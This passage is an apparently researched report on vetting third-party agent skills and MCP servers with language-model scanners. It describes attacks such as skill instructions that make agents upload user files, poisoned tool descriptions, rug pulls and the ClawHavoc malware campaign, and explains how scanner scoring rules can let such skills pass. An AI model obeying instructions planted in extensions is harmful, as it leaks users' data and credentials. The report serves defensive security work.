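# Can language models vet third-party plugins and skills for AI agents?

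## What are agent extensions, and how do malicious ones do harm?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, read and write files, search the web and send messages for the person who set it up. Much of what an agent can do comes from extensions, which are add-ons that third parties write and publish, like those for a web browser. People find extensions on public marketplaces, or hubs, such as skills.sh and ClawHub, the official hub of the open-source agent OpenClaw. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that another hub, SkillsMP, indexes over four million skill files, too many for any staff to read. SkillsMP doesn't check them, but other hubs use scanners, automated tools that judge whether an extension is safe. A model reviewer is a scanner in which a language model makes or shapes that judgment. How far a hub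 can rely on a model reviewer depends on what extensions contain and what attackers do with them.

### Skills, MCP servers and plugins

A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. The file starts with a few lines of metadata that give the skill's name and purpose, followed by instructions for a task in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent Claude Code in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI also support it.

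An agent loads installed skills in stages, as nlx64 describes in *Agent skills defensive automation*. When it starts, it loads only each skill's metadata. When a task matches a skill's description, the agent loads the full instructions, and it opens scripts and reference files only if the task requires them. A user can therefore keep dozens of skills installed while adding little to the model's context, the text that the model works from. Because skills are meant to be followed, their instructions enter that context as guidance once loaded.

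An MCP server is a running program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that Anthropic released in 2024. When the agent connects, the server returns a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a specification of the inputs, and a tool description, which explains what the tool does and when to use it. All of this enters the model's context before any tool has run. If the model picks a tool, the agent sends a request, the server runs its own code, and the result comes back to the model as more text. Some servers run on the user's computer and others on a machine that the server's author controls. A scanner can inspect the files of a local server but may have access only to the responses of a remote one.

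A plugin is a package for one particular agent product and bundles several components, typically skills, commands that the user can type, MCP servers and settings. Installing the plugin installs them all, so a reviewer who reads only the skill files has checked only part of it.

Extensions act with the user's privileges because the agent does. OpenClaw runs on its user's own machine and can execute shell commands, handle files and make network requests. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal warned in February 2026 that a bad skill can damage practically the entire system unless the user confines OpenClaw (*From Automation to Infection*, 2026). *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary malware has to break in or find a way to more privileges, whereas a skill typically receives full local privileges at installation, with little scrutiny and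 few requests for confirmation. Researchers at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, add that nothing separates a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through any service where the agent is already logged in. For many users, those services include email, calendars and chat.

Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, compares installing a skill or an MCP server to installing a software package without reading its code. The comparison fits a remote MCP server less exactly, because the server's code cannot access the user's disk. However, the server returns text to an agent that can.

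### Code that runs and text that the agent follows

Yang and colleagues distinguish two channels of harm. In the code channel, a script in the package does the damage when it runs. The security firm Koi found an example on ClawHub, a weather skill named rankaj. It contained a script that read the file where OpenClaw keeps its credentials and sent the contents to an outside address (*ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 2026). Koi also found prediction-market tools that worked as advertised but contained, among hundreds of lines of ordinary code, one line that gave the attacker control of the machine.

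An attack through the instruction channel needs no code. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a skill for summarizing CSV files, which are plain-text tables. Its SKILL.md sets out the job step by step. The user would want every step except the last, which directs the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. The user gets the summary, but the agent has also sent the data away, using its ordinary ability to make web requests. A program that searches packages for malicious code will find none in this skill.

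Staff at Google Cloud make the same distinction between files that execute and files that instruct for software projects in general, and they warn that instruction files matter for security even when they contain no exploit code. The harm can also be something other than theft. For example, VirusTotal found a skill for querying World Health Organization statistics that contained an instruction to report zero malaria incidence in Nigeria regardless of the data.

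Sometimes the text targets the user. Many OpenClaw skills come with setup steps, and users are used to pasting commands into a terminal or downloading a helper program when the documentation includes those steps. An attacker who writes malicious setup steps can leave the skill's own files clean. VirusTotal wrote "The malware is the workflow" about a fake finance skill of this kind that no antivirus engine flagged.

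Malicious skills often do harm through instructions rather than code. VirusTotal analyzed 6,637 malicious skills for *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) and found that 62% contained no malicious code. It found instructions hidden from human readers in only 90 of the 6,637 (1.4%), which it calls a lower bound. In most of the rest, anyone who opens the files can read the harmful passage, but its wording may make it look routine, so recognizing its purpose is harder than finding it.

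Liu and colleagues found that attackers tend to specialize. In their sample, skills that stole credentials by fetching and running remote code rarely also tried to manipulate the agent through instructions, and the negative correlation was statistically significant. Other attacks combine the two methods. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) that an attacker can put a misleading instruction in SKILL.md and a credential-harvesting script elsewhere in the folder, so that the theft happens only when the agent uses certain tools in a certain order. A scanner that checks each file separately can then pass them all.

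### Three attacks

Exfiltration means sending a user's data or credentials to someone who is not entitled to them. It is hidden when the extension also does its advertised job and the user gets no notice of the transfer. The CSV skill is an example in text, and rankaj is an example in code. The attack is hard to judge because many honest extensions send data out too. A translation skill, for example, has to send text to a translation service. Whether a transfer is theft depends on who receives the data and whether the user agreed, and often neither fact is visible in the line that makes the transfer.

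In tool-description poisoning, an attacker hides instructions to the model in an MCP server's tool description. The user usually sees only the tool's name and perhaps a short label, while the model receives the whole description as guidance. The description enters the model's context when the agent connects to the server, so it can influence the model even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool. The model may instead do the harm through another, legitimate tool, such as one that sends email.

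A rug pull is a change that makes an extension malicious after someone has reviewed or approved it. A publisher can release a clean skill, wait for people to install it, and then release a malicious update. The operator of a remote MCP server can alter its code or tool descriptions without changing anything on the user's machine. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that some attackers had cloned existing skills and added credential-stealing code later.

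### Malicious, suspicious and merely risky

Plenty of extensions are dangerous without being attacks. Their authors left passwords in the code, asked for more permissions than the job needs, or passed user input straight to the command line. VirusTotal met many such skills in February 2026 and put them down partly to hurried, AI-written code. Yang and colleagues sort skills by two questions, whether the author intends to compromise the user and whether the skill's behavior can cause damage:

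| Author's intent | Behavior can cause damage | No harmful behavior found |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Uncertain | Suspicious | Suspicious |
| Legitimate | Risky | Benign |

The table classifies skills mainly by their authors' intent. An attempt at theft counts as malicious even if it could never work, while a skill with a serious security hole counts only as risky if its author meant well. "Suspicious" covers cases such as unexplained scrambled code, where a reader cannot tell what the author intended. The distinction matters to a hub, which can ask an honest author for a fix but should ban a thief, though it may not matter to a user who loses data through a careless author's mistake. The categories also differ enormously in size.

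*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,984 skills from major hubs. It found at least one critical security issue in over 500 of them (13.4%) and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) flagged potentially risky patterns in 26.1% of skills, but could not distinguish malicious intent from developers' mistakes. Headlines claiming that a quarter of all skills are dangerous rest on figures like this, which give little indication of how many skills are attacks.

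### Attacks on record

The best-documented campaign struck ClawHub within weeks of its launch in January 2026. Anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could then publish there. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to January 27. On January 31, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one user, hightower6eu. Koi disclosed the attack on February 1. Its researcher Oren Yomtov, working with his own OpenClaw agent, had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. He attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

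The ClawHavoc skills posed as things people were searching for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 29 close misspellings of ClawHub's own name. The skills' documentation told users to install a supposed prerequisite, which was malware. Mac users received Atomic Stealer, a commercially sold program that steals saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and Windows users received a trojan that could log keystrokes.

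Published counts of the campaign range from the low hundreds to 1,184, mainly because people counted different things. Koi's 341 is a snapshot of skills live at the start of February. VirusTotal's 314, from February 2, covers only hightower6eu. By February 16, Koi's count had reached 824 and the catalog had grown to over 10,700 skills. Antiy counted 1,184 by including every malicious package that had ever appeared on ClawHub up to February 5, even those already removed. Twelve accounts uploaded these packages, with 677 coming from hightower6eu and 390 from one other account. Antiy's samples also include rankaj and a prediction-market backdoor, both of which Koi treated as separate from the campaign. Later publications, including Hossain and colleagues' and Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026), attribute all 1,184 to ClawHavoc, which somewhat overstates the campaign's size. Koi's snapshot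 is a better guide to what a user browsing ClawHub on a given day could have encountered.

When Antiy published, 60 packages from one of the twelve accounts were still available, with 14,285 downloads between them. Attackers also kept targeting OpenClaw. In November 2026, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a new count by the security company Acronis.

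Liu and colleagues studied two other sites more systematically. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, which index skills from public code repositories. They scanned the scripts with static rules, which match fixed patterns in files without running them, and used a language model to help check the prose instructions. This left 4,287 candidates. They ran each one in an isolated container stocked with decoy credentials and recorded what it did. At least one warning sign appeared in 762 cases, and two researchers read through all of these and identified 157 malicious skills. One actor, who mass-produced imitations of known brands from a template, accounted for 54.1% of them. The sites removed all 157 after the team reported them.

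The number could be too low, because nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each run lasted at most a minute. It could also be too high, because when Yang and colleagues reread the 157 skills using their intent-and-harm table, they judged 95 malicious, 34 benign, and the other 28 risky or suspicious. The two expert teams disagreed about two in five of the skills, even though both had the files, so any scanner's measured accuracy depends partly on which team's labels are used.

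In July 2026 the security company ESET reported on roughly 900,000 skills from public repositories. The number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 during the reporting period, and the number it considered suspicious rose from about 10,000 to over 25,000, according to *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026). But the number of skills ESET scanned also rose, from 60,000 to nearly 900,000 between March and May, according to Paubox's *Researchers find thousands of malicious AI skills as technique spreads*. The malicious share therefore fell from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 300. More malicious skills were in circulation, or at least being found, but ESET's figures are no evidence that hubs were getting worse on average.

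Put side by side, the studies disagree about the malicious share by a factor of more than a hundred:

| Study | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, February 1 | 2,857, all of ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, February 16 | over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | about 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 from major hubs | 76 payloads | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two indexes | 157 | 0.16% |
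| ESET, in Palmer | about 900,000 from public repositories | over 3,000 | about 0.3% |
| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 submitted for analysis | 6,637 | 18.5% |

The reported rates of malicious skills differ mostly because the skills came from different sources. Koi examined ClawHub during an attack. VirusTotal's 18.5% is the share among skills that people or programs submitted to a malware service, not the share in any hub. The broad collections of Liu and colleagues and of ESET probably come closest to the base rate, the share of all extensions in a hub that are malicious. Their figures put it between 1 in 600 and 1 in 300, though it can be thirty times higher during an attack on a young hub.

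### Vetting as a yes-or-no decision

Vetting is the assessment of an extension for threats before anyone installs or uses it. Scanners deliver their findings as scores, severity grades or long reports, but sooner or later a hub either blocks an extension or lets it through, and one can measure vetting as a yes-or-no classification. Yang and colleagues did this for six scanners, which they ran on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills after setting a rule for when each scanner's output amounts to a block. Here are the counts for skill-scanner, a product of the network company Cisco, when it used the language model Qwen3.6:

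| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 843 | 43 | 886 |
| Harmless skills | 105 | 486 | 591 |

Recall is the share of malicious skills that the scanner blocks, here 843 of 886, or 95.1%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it blocks, here 105 of 591, or 17.8%. Precision is the share of blocked skills that are malicious, here 843 of 948, or 88.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.919. The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a scanner that blocked only the single most blatant attack would have a low F1 despite its perfect precision.

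F1 can make a useless scanner look good. In this test, 60% of the skills are malicious, so a scanner that blocked every skill would have 100% recall, 60% precision and an F1 of 0.75. Precision also depends on the labels. Liu and colleagues report 99.6% precision for their behavioral verification, but by the labels of Yang and colleagues, only 60.5% of the 157 skills it identified are malicious.

Most importantly, precision depends on the base rate. Suppose a hub has 100,000 skills, 1 in 300 of them malicious, and skill-scanner performs there exactly as it did in the test. It would block 317 of the 333 malicious skills, but also about 17,700 of the 99,667 harmless ones. Precision would drop from 88.9% to under 2%, even though the scanner had not changed.

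## How does a language model review an extension?

Static rules are the fastest way to check a skill. ClawHub's rule engine, which Yang and colleagues call ClawHub-Mod, takes 0.05 seconds per skill. It compares each readable file with patterns for threats such as credential theft, assigns each match a severity and uses the matches to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Another rule-based tool, skillscan-security, also looks for combinations, such as a skill that both reads a secret and contacts the network. It looks for prompt injection (text written to redirect a model) by matching known phrases and scoring words like "ignore" and "instructions" that occur together.

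Such rules depend on wording, and an instruction can be worded in endless ways. One malicious skill that Yang and colleagues examined, supposedly a tool for analyzing lost bitcoin, has instructions for Windows users to download and run a program, and for Mac users to copy a script from a web page into the terminal. The text contains no command that a rule could match. The attacks in OASB, one of their test sets, are written in similar prose. On OASB, the rules in Cisco's skill-scanner blocked 7.5% of malicious skills, and those in SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, blocked 11.8%. Adding the language model Qwen3.6 raised these figures to 96.8% and 64.5%.

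Broader rules would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless skills. The skillscan-security rule for undeclared network access flags 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of harmless ones. A language model can instead weigh such access against the skill's stated purpose. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* uses a model to compare a skill's claimed behavior with what its code appears to do.

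All the model reviewers described here produce findings, each of which reports one problem and usually has a severity from LOW to CRITICAL. The designs differ mainly in whether the model can overrule the rules and in how findings lead to an extension being blocked.

### One prompt for the whole skill

Cisco's skill-scanner runs its rules before it calls a language model. Some rules match known malicious patterns, while others trace data through shell and Python code to check, for example, whether the contents of a private file reach a network request. The scanner then joins the skill's instructions and scripts into a single prompt, leaving out whatever exceeds its size limits, and calls the model once. According to Cisco's *Architecture*, the model also receives a list of the skill's files and the most serious findings from the rules. The model returns its own findings, each with a threat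 category, a severity and an explanation.

The scanner merges the two sets of findings. If a rule and the model report the same problem, the scanner keeps the higher severity. The model can therefore add findings or make them more severe, but it can't remove a rule's finding. The scanner blocks the skill if any finding is HIGH or CRITICAL, so a harmless skill that triggers a HIGH rule is blocked even if the model finds nothing wrong.

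Yang and colleagues tested this basic mode. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* also offers two options for discarding findings. One repeats the model's analysis several times and keeps only the findings that a majority of runs report. The other adds a second model pass to filter out false positives, including those from the rules.

### Specialized passes and a filter

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* lists the 64 patterns the tool looks for, in 16 categories, with their severities. After the rules have run, three model passes inspect each file for particular kinds of problem, such as prompt injection or a mismatch between what a skill declares and what it does. They are instructed to leave out patterns that the rules cover. Another model pass then checks all the findings, including those from the rules, against the files and keeps only those it confirms with a confidence of at least 0.6, so it can reject a rule's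 finding.

The scanner combines the remaining findings into a score out of 100. In NVIDIA's published table, a CRITICAL finding adds 50 points, a HIGH finding 25, a MEDIUM finding 10 and a LOW finding 5. If the skill contains executable scripts, the scanner multiplies the total by 1.3. A score of 20 or less means SAFE, 21 to 50 means CAUTION, and 51 or more means DO NOT INSTALL. Yang and colleagues count DO NOT INSTALL as a block.

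Under this table, no single finding can block a text-only skill, because even a CRITICAL one adds only 50 points. Six MEDIUM findings add up to 60 and do block it. A long, benign skill with many small flaws can therefore score worse than a short, malicious one whose only finding is theft.

SkillSpector evidently doesn't follow the table exactly. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) shows a sample scan of a deliberately malicious skill from the security firm Trail of Bits. The skill claims to summarize CSV files but also prints every environment variable, which is where programs often keep passwords and keys. SkillSpector reported one HIGH and one MEDIUM finding and scored the skill 31, but the table would give 35, or 45.5 with the multiplier for the skill's script. All three scores fall in the CAUTION range, so the skill would pass. Cisco's scanner reported no findings. The commands in the example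 supply no key for a model, so both scanners probably used only their rules.

### Agents that read the files

AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses an agent that works in three stages of up to 80 steps each. The agent first searches and reads the skill's files to learn what the skill is for. It then compares the behavior described in SKILL.md with the implementation and writes up problems with supporting evidence. Finally, it reviews its own findings, drops those it considers infeasible or false alarms, and merges duplicates.

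AI-Infra-Guard starts from a safety score of 100 and subtracts a penalty for each remaining finding. It does not output a final verdict, so Yang and colleagues chose a cutoff and counted a score of 60 or below as a block. One HIGH or CRITICAL finding, or two MEDIUM ones, is enough for a block. A different cutoff would change the scanner's measured accuracy.

The other agent-based reviewer, skill-vetter, is itself a skill, published on ClawHub by a user named spclaudehome, so anyone who uses it must first trust a third-party skill. A coding agent follows its checklist, checking the reviewed skill's source, reading every file for warning signs such as credential access or scrambled code, and assessing whether the permissions fit the stated purpose. The agent then assigns a risk level and writes a report with a verdict, without adding up points. A verdict of DO_NOT_INSTALL counts as a block.

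Yang and colleagues ran skill-vetter in Claude Code, where it could read and search files but not access the web or run code. Their test sets also lacked information about the skills' publishers, which limited the source check.

### The CSV skill in each design

Yang and colleagues report no scan results for the CSV skill described earlier, whose last step uploads the user's file. But the scanners' rules show what would determine whether they flag it.

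In skill-scanner, the static rules would probably match nothing, because the upload step is written as a sentence rather than a command. The skill is short enough to fit into the prompt, so the model's input would include both the upload step and the description, which mentions only summaries. If the model reports the step, the verdict depends on the severity it assigns. A HIGH rating blocks the skill, while a MEDIUM rating adds a note to the report and lets the skill through.

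SkillSpector's patterns include sending data to an external address (MEDIUM), instructions to transmit the agent's context externally (HIGH), and a mismatch between description and behavior (MEDIUM). If the scanner reports all three and its filter keeps them, they total 45 points under the published table, which means CAUTION, and the skill passes. The same findings in a folder that also contained a harmless script would total 58.5 points, and the skill would be blocked. The final scoring step can therefore let a skill through even if every model pass detects the data theft.

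AI-Infra-Guard's agent would find only one file, with no code to compare against the description. It could still flag the upload as unnecessary for summarizing a table, and a single HIGH finding would lower the score to 60 or below. But the finding would first have to pass the agent's own review, which in the tests sometimes dismissed real attacks because the skill contained no code.

With skill-vetter, the agent goes from its assessment to a verdict without a formula. It should notice that the upload doesn't fit the skill's purpose, but it may recommend installing the skill once someone removes that step. That recommendation counts as a pass because the skill still contains the malicious step.

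The table shows what happens if the upload step is the scanner's only finding, using NVIDIA's published points for SkillSpector:

| Severity of the upload step | skill-scanner | SkillSpector | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIUM | Pass | Pass (10 points) | Pass |
| HIGH | Block | Pass (25 points) | Block |
| CRITICAL | Block | Pass (50 points) | Block |

### Which hub runs which scanner

Yang and colleagues recorded what each hub ran in fall 2026. ClawHub adds its own reviewer, ClawScan, which gives the final verdict.

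| Hub | Scanners |
|---|---|
| ClawHub | ClawHub-Mod, SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard, ClawScan |
| skills.sh | Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk Agent Scan, Socket |
| skillmd.com | SkillMD Review, skill-scanner, SkillSpector |
| SkillsMP | None |
| skills.rest | None |

The three services on skills.sh belong to security companies that run the analysis on their own machines, so outsiders can see the results but can't inspect how the services reach them. Snyk's *doc-analyzer* (2026) shows a skill marked "Warn" with medium risk because it processes documentation from the public web, where someone else could have planted instructions. The rating reflects that exposure and is not evidence about the author's intent.

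These scanners mostly review skills. Other tools, such as mcp-scan, check the tool descriptions of MCP servers.

### ClawHub's move to a model as judge

ClawHub at first relied on VirusTotal alone to review skills, under a partnership that OpenClaw announced after the ClawHavoc attack. It sent each new skill to VirusTotal, where Code Insight, a reviewer built on Google's Gemini model, analyzed the whole package starting from SKILL.md. ClawHub automatically approved skills classified as benign, attached a warning to those classified as suspicious and blocked downloads of those classified as malicious. It also rescanned all active skills daily. OpenClaw warned that this would not catch everything.

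ClawHub was also developing its own model reviewer. ClawHub's *Skill Forge* (2026) shows a ClawScan verdict from February 15, made using OpenAI's small model GPT-5 mini. ClawScan marked a skill suspicious because the skill's instructions used network access, files and credentials that its metadata didn't declare.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* that in June, ClawHub added SkillSpector and began using ClawScan, an agent built on OpenAI's Codex, to decide how to label each skill. ClawScan weighed the results from ClawHub's static rules, VirusTotal and SkillSpector together with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history, then labeled the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings alone could not block a skill.

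*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills. The scanners agreed less often than OpenClaw had expected. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and just 0.69% of the catalog was flagged by all three. Any two scanners both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

The low overlap partly reflects how many skills each scanner flags. According to Mitchell, SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and VirusTotal 5,225, so even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, they would have shared only 15.9% of their combined positives. VirusTotal and the static rules are a fairer comparison because the static rules flagged a similar number of skills, 4,434. Their overlap could have been as high as 85% but was at most 10.4%, so these two do seem to detect different things.

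ClawScan labeled 206 of the skills malicious (0.3%) and 25,504 suspicious (38%). VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the malicious group, and SkillSpector only 6.8%. OpenClaw sees this difference as a reason to use a model as the judge, because a skill that could do a lot of harm isn't necessarily malicious. One skill had 173 SkillSpector findings, yet ClawScan labeled it only suspicious. The percentages don't show which scanner is more accurate, because ClawScan saw the scanners' results before deciding, so the percentages partly reflect how much weight it gave to VirusTotal.

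SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills in the ClawHub audit reports that Yang and colleagues collected, so a hub could hardly let it block skills by itself.

ClawHub's published configuration from July paired SkillSpector and the static rules with a Codex agent running GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort (OpenClaw). The agent works in a temporary folder that holds a copy of the skill, its metadata and the scanners' reports, so it can read the files before writing its verdict. ClawHub later added Tencent's scanner under the name A.I.G. One version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* still listed VirusTotal as a source of malware data, but OpenClaw later removed it. The audit now consists of SkillSpector, A.I.G. and ClawScan's own risk analysis.

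ClawScan checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and actual content fit together. It accepts powerful behavior if the skill discloses it and needs it for its purpose. The audit shows users one of four main results. "Pass" means it found nothing above low risk, "Review" means they should read the findings before installing, "Warn" means there is a serious concern, and "Malicious" means they should not install the skill.

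OpenClaw also guards against gaps in the review. ClawHub accepts ClawScan's output only if it comes with a receipt for the files the model inspected. The receipt is tied to a file's hash and a random challenge. ClawHub rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, because the current version of A.I.G. can't inspect them.

Under this arrangement, a CAUTION from SkillSpector would not by itself decide the verdict on the CSV skill, because ClawScan would also read the upload step. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, but not ClawScan. Their results describe the scanners that supply its evidence and don't measure how well ClawHub's final verdicts protect users.

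### What a review costs

Yang and colleagues measured the average time and number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per skill, and estimated costs from public prices for model access. The models were the open-weight Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Scanner | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | 11,300 tokens, 69 s, $0.0004 | 9,400 tokens, 69 s, $0.0013 | 8,200 tokens, 22 s, $0.031 |
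| SkillSpector | 73,200 tokens, 160 s, $0.0032 | 65,600 tokens, 134 s, $0.010 | 49,300 tokens, 21 s, $0.162 |
| skill-vetter | 95,400 tokens, 78 s, $0.0012 | 115,600 tokens, 137 s, $0.0072 | 175,600 tokens, 70 s, $0.506 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 306,200 tokens, 116 s, $0.0047 | 209,000 tokens, 271 s, $0.017 | 169,500 tokens, 110 s, $0.553 |

Scanning with rules alone takes between 0.05 and 25 seconds and incurs no model fees. Among the reviewers that use a model, Skill-scanner uses the fewest tokens because it calls the model only once. The times also depend on the setup, since the team ran the two open-weight models on its own hardware and reached GPT-5.4 through a commercial service. It also turned off Qwen3.6's reasoning for AI-Infra-Guard, because a single audit otherwise took over 1,000 seconds.

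The choice of model affects cost more than the choice of design. At these averages, reviewing the 85,130 ClawHub skills the team collected would cost about $34 using skill-scanner with Qwen3.6, and about $47,000 using AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4. Across the twelve combinations, those that used more tokens weren't more accurate.

Scanning SkillsMP's four million skill files once by the cheapest method would cost only about $1,600, so model fees alone don't explain why it has no scanner. A hub that reviews every update, as ClawHub does, pays continually. According to Mitchell, ClawScan processes thousands of published events a day and uses millions of tokens.

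### Sending only the suspicious passages

A language model that reads an entire skill costs more to run on longer skills, and it may overlook one malicious line among pages of ordinary documentation. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) addresses both problems with Locate-and-Judge, a scanner in which a small model selects passages for a larger model to judge.

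A parser first splits the skill into headings, paragraphs, lists, code blocks and similar passages. The small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, then processes the whole skill. It is prompted to understand the instructions that determine how an agent should behave, not to judge whether the skill is malicious. The scanner uses the model's attention weights rather than any answer it might give. These weights are internal numbers that express how strongly the model draws on each piece of the text.

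For each token *i*, the scanner averages the attention that the token receives over the model's last four layers, all of their attention heads, and all positions in the text that follows the skill in the prompt. This gives a value *A<sub>i</sub>*, and a passage's score is the sum over its tokens:

score(*s*) = Σ<sub>*i* in *s*</sub> *A<sub>i</sub>*

The scanner keeps the five highest-scoring passages and sends each one, with a little surrounding text, to DeepSeek-V4, which estimates the probability that the passage contains a malicious instruction. If the highest estimate exceeds a threshold, the scanner flags the skill. The team set the threshold so that it produced no false alarms on 151 test skills.

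Locate-and-Judge assumes that an injected instruction must attract a model's attention to work. But an attack targets the user's agent, and the method measures attention in a much smaller model. Whether the two models attend to the same passages has to be tested. In a test with only 21 malicious skills, the method's top five passages included the injected one 86% of the time, and its top ten did so 95% of the time. Counting suspicious keywords also reached 86% with five passages but didn't improve with ten.

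Etteib and colleagues ran the scanner on 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh. The judge read an average of 660 tokens per skill, compared with 1,878 when it read each skill in full, and the estimated cost fell from $76 to $34. These reductions, by factors of 2.8 and 2.2, are smaller than the order of magnitude claimed in the abstract. The 660 tokens exclude what the small model read. The savings should be greater for long skills, because the judge reads at most five passages from each.

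The judge also seems to catch more attacks when it reads less text. Human reviewers confirmed 82 malicious skills that posed as harmless tools. Locate-and-Judge had flagged 68 of them, and the same judge reading the full text had flagged 37. The 82 include only skills that at least one of the two methods had flagged, so the comparison leaves out any attack that both missed.

Reading the full text still caught 22 malicious skills that Locate-and-Judge missed. In 13 of them, the attack was a one-line installer that the parser hadn't separated from the surrounding text, so the small model never ranked it separately. Etteib and colleagues suggest a lightweight second pass over the full text to catch these cases. Locate-and-Judge focuses on instructions in SKILL.md and leaves most attacks in separate scripts to other tools.

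## How many malicious skills do reviewers catch, and how many harmless ones do they block?

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on the same 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Four of the scanners serve public hubs. The other two, skillscan-security and skill-vetter, are community tools that had outperformed hub scanners in earlier benchmarks. The team ran skill-scanner and SkillSpector with and without a language model, and tested every scanner that uses a model with each of Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4. None of the scanners executed the skills they judged.

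The skills came from seven datasets. Two contain skills found on public hubs, and five contain attacks that researchers wrote or planted in ordinary skills. The team accepted the existing labels for the constructed attacks, reread all the skills from hubs, and dropped every skill it judged merely risky or suspicious. The test therefore contains only clear cases and omits the careless and ambiguous skills that a hub also has to judge.

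| Scanner | Model | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's rules | none | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.139 |
| skillscan-security | none | 85.1% | 50.4% | 0.771 |
| skill-scanner | none | 36.1% | 12.0% | 0.501 |
| skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 0.919 |
| skill-scanner | DeepSeek-V4 | 94.1% | 17.6% | 0.914 |
| skill-scanner | GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 16.6% | 0.885 |
| SkillSpector | none | 52.0% | 17.3% | 0.636 |
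| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% | 0.793 |
| SkillSpector | DeepSeek-V4 | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.890 |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 0.902 |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 0.943 |
| skill-vetter | DeepSeek-V4 | 92.4% | 7.1% | 0.938 |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | 0.879 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Qwen3.6 | 87.5% | 13.6% | 0.891 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | DeepSeek-V4 | 79.8% | 7.3% | 0.864 |
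| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 0.898 |

The highest F1 came from skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which missed 62 malicious skills and blocked 37 harmless ones. ClawHub's rules blocked no harmless skills but caught only 66 malicious ones, 61 of them from a single dataset. Among the scanners without a model, only skillscan-security had high recall, and it blocked half of the harmless skills. It also failed to finish on 53 malicious skills, which the table leaves out. Counting those as misses lowers its recall to 80.0%.

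Every scanner that used a model had a higher F1 than every scanner that used only rules, though the gap between the lowest-scoring scanner with a model and the highest-scoring one without was small (0.793 against 0.771). Adding a model to skill-scanner raised recall from 36.1% to between 88.1% and 95.1%, but it also raised the false-positive rate because the model can only add findings. SkillSpector's model can also remove findings, and with Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 it removed more false alarms than it added.

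The choice of model changed the results about as much as the choice of scanner. Switching skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 raised recall by 1.6 points and made the false-positive rate almost five times as high. GPT-5.4 gave the best F1 in SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard and the worst in the other two scanners, so the ranking of models depends on the scanner, and a scanner's accuracy figure means little without knowing which model it used.

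### Skills from hubs and skills from laboratories

The pooled figures hide large differences between the datasets, which the next table shows for two scanners, both using Qwen3.6. The number of harmless skills blocked can be calculated from the recall and F1 that Yang and colleagues published for each dataset. It equals 2 × TP ÷ F1 − 2 × TP − FN, where TP is the number of malicious skills caught and FN is the number missed.

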